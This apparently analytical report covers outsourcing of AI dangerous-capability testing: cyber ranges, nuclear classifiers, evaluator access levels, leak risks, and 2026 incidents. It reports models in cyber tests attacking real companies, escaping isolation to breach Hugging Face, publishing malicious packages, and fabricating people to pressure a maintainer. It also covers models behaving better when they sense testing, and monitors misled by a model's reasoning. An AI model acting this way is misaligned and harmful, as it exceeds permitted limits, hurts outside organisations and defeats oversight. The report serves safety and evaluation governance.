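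For these tests, the institute and its partners supplied the network and their knowledge of how organisations defend themselves. OpenAI supplied versions of the models without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have.

A large developer could judge much of this work unaided. The agent had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password, and its success is easy to check. Security engineers could also follow the attack in the logs. They would probably find it harder to judge how closely the simulation resembles the networks real attackers encounter. The National Cyber Security Centre works with many organisations, so it has a better basis for comparison. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.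 He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The router mistake shows why a developer should ask for more than a score. All 23 completed runs by the two Astra models count as successes, and a developer who saw only that total would not know that the models had a head start.

Ranges suit a release schedule better than laboratory trials do. Building one takes months, but the UK AI Security Institute can do this before a new model arrives and then test the model in days. But ranges become obsolete quickly, as Zero Energy's short useful life suggests. Testing each model once also isn't enough, since the Mythos Preview checkpoint that solved Cooling Tower was a later version of a model the institute had already tested. The institute concluded that estimates of what the best models can do may need to change even when no new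 model comes out.

### Nuclear knowledge that a company can't hold

A developer can hire biologists and security engineers, but hiring alone won't give it access to classified knowledge. If a model gives a detailed answer about weapon design, an employee without a clearance can't tell whether it is correct, and an expert with a clearance may be breaking the law by telling them. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic has said that the sensitivity of this information makes the risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

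Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

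In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier, built with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It also checked the classifier's decisions on more than 300 invented prompts instead of customers' conversations. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic. The announcement came about 16 months after the first red teaming.

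A list of warning signs is a clever way to share expertise because it lets Anthropic act on the NNSA's knowledge without learning all of it. Anthropic supplied the model and the traffic on which the classifier now runs, but it couldn't judge the whole result alone. It could measure how often the classifier agreed with the NNSA, but it couldn't tell whether the NNSA was right or had left something off the list. With about 300 prompts, changing the labels on three would move the accuracy by one percentage point, and Anthropic would have little basis for disputing the change.

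Anthropic says that early data from real conversations suggest the classifier works well. It also planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Sharing it would save a lot of duplicated work, but if all developers start from the same list, they will all have the same gaps.

### Few suppliers to choose from

A developer can replace a grading contractor, but it has no alternative evaluator for questions about American nuclear secrets and only slightly more choice in biology. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine deep subject knowledge with skill at elicitation.

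According to the METR account, the main barrier to further laboratory trials is a shortage of people, especially those who can organise a large study, and cost matters less. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a written biology test. Future studies will need even scarcer people. To test whether AI helps experts design new weapons, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts instead of students and decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved.

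The biology field is so small that reviewers often know the work already. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis has four authors, and two of them appear in the original paper's acknowledgements, one for helping with the trial and one for commenting on the manuscript. The reanalysis still found a serious problem, but a developer that wanted a reviewer with no connection to the trial would have had few candidates.

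The UK government is trying to expand the supply of specialists. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, mostly in free use of their models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's description of the lab. Its first projects are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, and they don't include testing AI models. The lab may make evaluators harder to hire for a while, since it will compete for many of the same biologists.

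Specialists who are available still need time and help from the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy takes almost two days. Several runs can go at once, but a week leaves little time to work out why a model succeeded or to repeat the test after finding a mistake. Supervising outsiders for longer also takes more of the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

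### Buying work that the developer can't fully check

A developer should arrange specialist work long before it has a model to test. Helping to fund a permanent laboratory team makes more sense than commissioning a trial for each release, because assembling the team takes longer than any release schedule allows. The developer also needs safeguards ready before the results arrive. According to the METR account, safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will respond too late.

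It also helps to employ at least one person in each field who can question the specialists. One molecular biologist couldn't have run the Active Site trial alone, but might well have asked why 56 people with the right materials produced only 12 correct results. The contract should give that person the notebooks, transcripts and logs as well as the final report, and allow a second outside specialist to examine them.

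In classified work, the developer can't see the reasons behind a label. To check the labels, it could ask a second group of cleared experts to label the same prompts independently. The developer would then know how often the two groups disagree without learning anything secret.

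## Protecting secrets when outsiders do the testing

In the nuclear tests, the government kept secrets from the developer. More often, the developer has the secrets and must decide how much a tester needs to see. Routine testing can need as much secrecy as attack research, because a model's answers about pathogens could do far more harm if misused than a new way to make a chatbot swear.

### What can leak, and whom it harms

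The worst loss for a developer would be the weights of an unreleased model, which are the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take them back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A thief can also make a rough copy without the weights by sending a model a very large number of queries and training another model on the answers.

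A leaked login to a helpful-only version of a model would mostly harm the public. Charnock and colleagues point out that even without a leak, a malicious evaluator could use such a version for help with a cyberattack.

A contractor may have to keep an attack secret for a few weeks, because it is much less useful to a thief once engineers have fixed the flaw it exploits. But a correct protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret indefinitely, because it remains hazardous even after the developer fixes its models.

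A leak of private test questions harms everyone who relies on the test. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions, and then a fifth of the questions leak into its training data with their answers. It will score about 52% (20% from memory, plus 40% of the remaining 80%), and later models will have the same advantage until somebody writes new questions. The inflated score could cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous knowledge. The error is more dangerous on a test of safeguards, because a developer that trains against the leaked prompts will make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Outside evaluators also have to protect their questions from the developer, since every query they send passes through the developer's servers.

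If details of training data and methods leak, the harm falls mostly on the developer, because a competitor could copy them. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally pass on such knowledge. The broad experience that makes these evaluators useful also creates this risk. Using only in-house testers wouldn't eliminate the risk of leaks, though. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models.

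### What each level of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from access to information about it. They use a few technical terms to define their levels of access. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer, and gradients measure how small changes inside the model would alter the result. Log-probabilities show how likely each possible next word was. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new data.

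| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints or a helpful-only version | Whether the prompts tried bring out a dangerous ability or an obvious weakness | Successful attacks, or a version that doesn't refuse |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Log-probabilities, some activations, the safety classifiers' responses, fine-tuning | How often a behaviour occurs, and a firmer upper limit on ability | Clues to the model's design, and ways to remove its safeguards |
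| Full internals (white-box) | All activations and gradients, the classifiers themselves, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets | Signs of hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Surrounding material | Details of training data, system prompt, internal test results, safeguard designs | Whether the developer's claims hold up, and why a model failed a task | Training methods and known weaknesses |

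Log-probabilities let an evaluator measure rare behaviours with far fewer queries. If a model picks the harmful option in a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can read the probability of that option after a single query. The gain is smaller for long answers, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

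Background material from the developer helps evaluators interpret a model's behavior. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may show that the developer told it to refuse. Developers can also share their internal results in varying detail. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Such a statement reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator has to trust the developer. Full transcripts would let the evaluator check the claim, though they may contain hazardous biological information or a list of unrepaired flaws.

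One kind of access often can't replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. An evaluator with only a few days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1), which they consider suitable for minor updates, consists of queries and minimal information. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and more detailed information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 adds full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a commercial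 model with private weights.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert borrow these labels but define them differently. They place raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. The two sides of a contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore expect different things, so the contract should list the items to be shared instead. The label "black-box" can also mislead, because it sounds like the safest choice but can include access to a helpful-only model.

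Some outsiders get no access before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. An evaluator without early access can test only the public version, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do, and can't find a danger until people are already using the model.

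### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of security failure. They based the ratings on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives most of their ratings, and a dash marks combinations they considered not applicable.

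| Type of access | Model theft | Copying of methods | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
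| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A developer can use the matrix by looking up the rows that a task requires. A contractor who runs fixed prompts needs only the first row, and a grader needs only evaluation data, where the main danger is carelessness. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model has to change its internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access overall.

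They then match each type of failure with precautions. To prevent theft, they suggest environments that block exports, logs of each session, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To keep jailbreaks from leaking, they suggest a limited period for red teaming and an agreed procedure for reporting the findings. They make the developer responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. Charnock and colleagues instead base their precautions on the type of access. For access to model internals, they suggest that the developer keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a software interface or on-site. For sensitive internal reports, they suggest redacting details that aren't central to the results, or sharing the reports only with evaluators that have strong security.

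Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the ratings don't estimate how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do. Google supported the project, which does not cover government evaluators. The matrix deals mainly with threats to the model. It rates evaluation data as low for "weaponisation", which seems too low if the results include a working biological protocol. It also has no column for the damage that leaked questions do to later tests.

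### The Mythos and Mercor cases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had viewed.

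Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes more of the account. The person worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. It kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. The person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

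Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment. Neither statement confirms that the group used the model.

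No one has shown that the access began in safety-evaluation work, either. Bloomberg's source said the permission came from contract work "evaluating" Anthropic's models, which could mean testing for dangerous abilities or rating ordinary answers for quality.

The group reportedly learned Anthropic's naming format from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including recruits' personal information. Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. Tom's Hardware reports the breach and Meta's pause as fact, but only Bloomberg's unnamed source connects the breach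 to Mythos. Nothing in these reports suggests that the breach started in a safety evaluation.

If the accounts are right, a developer could have vetted every contractor at Mercor and still have suffered the breach, because the weak point was software that Mercor used. The Mythos group seems to have combined a naming format with a login meant for other work, each fairly harmless on its own. These cases don't show how often supplier access goes wrong, because nobody has counted the suppliers that kept their clients' secrets, and Hurel and colleagues note that public disclosure of incidents remains limited.

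### What evaluators miss when they see too little

Restricting testers' access protects secrets, but it can make their evaluation wrong. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, makes this argument about tests for deception and other behaviour that could lead people to lose control of a model. Recent models sometimes recognise signs of a test (evaluation awareness) and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A tester who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether the good behaviour would continue after release.

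Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, to measure how reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so an ordinary test could have missed almost half of the covert behaviour. In another comparison, they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These measurements required editing the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

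Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. A newer Anthropic method, which turns activations into readable text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. A model may show internal signs that a situation resembles a test without changing its behaviour. Apollo also evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from wider access. But the o3 experiment directly measured a change in behaviour. Developers also use these methods in their own testing, so they can't easily argue that outsiders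 only need to query the model.

Apollo's main proposal is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to each type that in-house testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo's minimum access for loss-of-control tests includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a way to suppress evaluation awareness during tests, outsiders should be able to use it too.

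This is reasonable for tests of deception, but many other tasks don't require it. A contractor who grades answers doesn't need activations, and Active Site's laboratory trial needed models that would answer questions but didn't need their gradients. Apollo suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work but leaves the technical details to researchers. According to Charnock and colleagues, privacy-preserving tools such as secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer processes it, probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

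### Choosing the precautions

A developer can split contract work so that no contractor sees the whole task. One firm could run known attacks while another grades the model's answers with the attack wording removed. The graders would then see which forbidden question the model answered but not how to make it answer.

However, splitting the work among several suppliers makes a leak more likely. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, using five instead of one raises the chance of at least one leak from 2% to nearly 10%. The developer benefits only if leaking one piece would do much less harm than leaking the whole, and if outsiders can't easily combine the pieces, as the Mythos group reportedly did. Graders who see only part of a transcript are also more likely to miss something strange. Splitting also doesn't suit an independent evaluator, which has to see enough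 of the evidence to reach its own conclusion.

For that kind of evaluator, working on the developer's premises is usually better. The weights and documents stay where they are, and the evaluator can still examine them closely. Charnock and colleagues list supervised reading rooms, escorts and bans on wireless connections, which other industries already use. The developer still has to check that the test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration connected one partner's tests to the open internet. On-site work also makes it easier for the developer to see the evaluator's private questions, so the contract should forbid the developer from training on them and set a date for deleting them from the developer's logs. The contract should also specify who can remove secrets from the evaluator's report.

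Before giving outside testers access, the developer should vet them and assess the security of the firm that employs them. This takes time, and strict requirements could exclude small nonprofits from a field that already has few evaluators. The developer should match the vetting to the material, since someone who grades harmless answers doesn't need the same checks as someone who uses a helpful-only model.

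According to Bloomberg's source, the person in the Mythos case already had permission to use Anthropic's models, so vetting alone probably wouldn't have prevented it, but narrower permissions might have. Each login should work only for the models named in the contract and expire automatically when the job ends. A developer can easily test these limits by trying a contractor's login on a model outside the contract, and trying it again the day after the work finishes. Hurel and colleagues also recommend looking for dormant evaluation accounts.

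The contract should require suppliers to report a breach within a fixed number of hours, including a breach at one of their own suppliers. The developer then has to cancel logins, change any addresses that outsiders could now guess, and replace exposed test questions.

A developer can sometimes detect a leak that its supplier hasn't noticed. It could split its test questions at random into two sets and always keep one inside the company. If a new model scores 52% on the set that suppliers have handled and 40% on the other, the first set has probably leaked. With 300 questions in each set, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

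## Running the tests safely: who answers for the test environment

Besides guarding against leaks, testers have to control what a model can reach from inside a test, and in 2026 several testers failed to. Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-5, ran tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which the developers' models attacked real computer systems. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake had left a connection open.

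### What happened at Irregular

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises on simulated networks, where the goal was to find hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where Claude could look for the text.

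Anthropic found the open connection only after OpenAI disclosed an accident of its own on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
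- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

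When Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the attack.

The review had also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had overlooked. In one of those runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

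The public heard about the other developers gradually. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website, again because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Meta confirmed an incident the same week. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, as Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

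### One fault or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue, which it traces to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario.

The two companies may be counting different things. Irregular's account focuses on the scenario with the unlucky company name, which affected several customers. Its other scenarios could have had the same open connection, and Irregular acknowledges that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls.

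This disagreement affects how many test runs Irregular's customers should recheck. If the fault was limited to one scenario, a developer needs to check only the runs that used it. If several scenarios had the wrong setting, the developer should re-examine everything Irregular ran for it during that period. Anthropic's account gives more detail about the separate scenarios, so the wider search is safer. Customers can't count on learning more from the press, since Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

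Anthropic also changed its mind about how much to blame the models. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a more cautious model would have made less use of it.

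### How the division of work hid the fault

Anthropic says it told Claude in the evaluation prompt that the model had no internet access, but Irregular had built the environment where the test ran. The test was safe only if the prompt matched the network settings, and neither company noticed that it didn't.

The public statements don't settle how the problem arose. Anthropic referred to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and he blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Neither company has published the instructions for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic asked for isolation and didn't get it, or each company assumed the other had arranged it.

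This kind of mistake is easy to make at a company that runs some tests with internet access and others without it. Irregular sometimes deliberately allows controlled access, because real attackers can use the internet. The company also works quickly, typically running thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Developers share responsibility for the time pressure, because their release schedules largely determine that pace.

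Lahav said Irregular fixed the fault in a day, but the first known attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests finished. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

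A larger sample would not have helped much. Reading a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, or about 1,400 transcripts, would have given only a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six bad runs. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. Testing the network would have been far easier, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it.

Four customers relied on the same supplier, so they all had the same problem. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the technology chief of the IT company Advania UK argues that the industry depends on a thin, overstretched layer of outside testers. Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily make accidents more common, though. Suppose each test environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year. Four developers with separate environments have about a 19% chance that at least one is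 affected, but almost no chance that all four are. If they share one environment, both chances are 5%.

When a shared supplier pauses evaluations, as Irregular did with the affected ones, all the developers that depend on it lose its help at the same time, possibly just before a release. However, a shared supplier can also warn every customer as soon as one of them finds a fault. OpenAI learned of the problem within a week of Anthropic starting its search.

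### OpenAI's own test and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an in-house test, so no misunderstanding with a contractor was involved. OpenAI's staff were testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

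OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, and the attack was under way within days.

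Information also failed to pass between teams inside one company. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the agents' behaviour.

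The choice of tasks probably made matters worse. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent that rarely gives up and can't succeed by permitted means has a reason to try others.

Testing in-house also put OpenAI's own systems at risk. The agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. Anthropic says the Irregular evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

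### The UK AI Security Institute's tests with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, some of them aimed at real people.

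Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, and it acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

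The instructions were incomplete too. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

Better instructions might not have stopped Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in later experiments, it continued even after testers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

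### Would in-house testing have been safer?

| | Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the environment | Contractor | Developer | Government institute |
| Was internet access intended? | No | No | Yes |
| What allowed the accident | A configuration mistake | Unknown software flaws | Access without tight enough limits |
| First known activity outside the test's limits | January 2026 | May 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
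| What led testers to stop | A customer's review, 23 July | A security alert, 19 July | A security alert, 28 July |

In-house testing would have removed one cause of the Irregular incidents, the chance of a misunderstanding between two companies. It might also have shortened the delay, since a developer can read its own network logs without asking anyone.

But in-house teams make configuration mistakes too. When Anthropic searched recent evaluations of unreleased models in its own test environments, it found several misconfigurations that the models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. The OpenAI case caused more damage than you would expect from an ordinary configuration mistake, and it happened entirely under the developer's control. Outside testing doesn't always go wrong, though. After an initial scan of its evaluations, METR (2026) reported no evidence that agents had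 hacked anyone outside them.

Three cases can't give a reliable accident rate for each arrangement. The testers used different models and tasks, and nobody knows how many other organisations have checked their old runs. In all three cases, though, the testers weren't watching the runs with a live monitor that could stop them.

A developer therefore shouldn't bring this work in-house just to make it safer. For the most dangerous tests, a contractor's separate network could even be an advantage if the developer itself verifies that the network is isolated. Handing over fixed tests of cyber agents is reasonable only if someone is clearly responsible for the test environment, although common proposals treat running fixed tests as the easy part to hand over.

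### What to settle before a run

The contract should name one person responsible for isolation, because if two people share the job, each may assume the other has checked it. This person should usually be an engineer at the organisation that controls the machines, who can change the settings. The other organisation should appoint someone who can refuse to let a run start.

For each test, the in-house team and the contractor should write down whether the model may use the internet and, if so, for what. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards to manage risk. If an agent needs software from the internet, testers can often download it first and put a copy inside the environment.

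Both sides should then check the environment together. They try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and record whether the attempt fails. They also search for real domains that match the fictional names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular had a process for checking names, but its initial review missed the match.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar practices. Testers must verify isolation before every evaluation and should confirm that the task has a solution. Before the real test, they should also let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If such a claim is false, the model has a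 reason to doubt everything else it has been told about the exercise.

These checks take time, and a contractor with a 48-hour deadline has an incentive to skip them. The contract should let the contractor postpone a run that fails a check and still receive its full fee.

### Watching the run

Live log review is difficult because a cyber test is full of behaviour that looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing security tools flag most of the model's legitimate actions. It also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor has to check whether the test allows each target, so that it can ignore an attack on a simulated server and stop one on a real company.

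Monitoring shouldn't depend on the model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A record of which addresses the model contacted is harder to dispute. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviours in its tests.

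Someone also has to act on the alert. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. A contract can adopt the same limit and give people on both sides the power to stop a run. The Anthropic runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow response could have cut most of them short. The two sides should practise a shutdown before the first test, as the Australian guidance also recommends.

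If the monitor fails, the run should stop. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises American guidance from October 2026, which calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. After its accident, AISI similarly paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, added tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

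### Finding a fault after the test

A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the harness or environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether the customer shared the infrastructure with others. A general statement that the environment was isolated is of little use if it turns out to be false.

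Such records might have made Anthropic's second search unnecessary. The first search used an AI agent to look for runs with possible internet access, and it missed a set of them. With a reliable record of each run's network settings, staff could have listed the affected runs directly.

SC Media also recommends giving customers the right to have their old runs checked for any faulty configuration discovered later, which requires the contractor to keep logs long enough for such checks. Large developers may get an answer just by asking, but smaller customers may need the contractual right. It would be reasonable to start by keeping settings for several years and full transcripts for at least one year, since Anthropic's earliest known incident was discovered only after about seven months. Transcripts that contain hazardous material need stricter storage than the settings do.

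The duty to report security breaches should extend to faults in the test environment, even if another customer's test revealed them. The contractor can describe the fault and list the affected runs without naming that customer. It should also notify the developer of every model involved. AISI told OpenAI about its incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it, which is slow if the developer may be running similar tests elsewhere.

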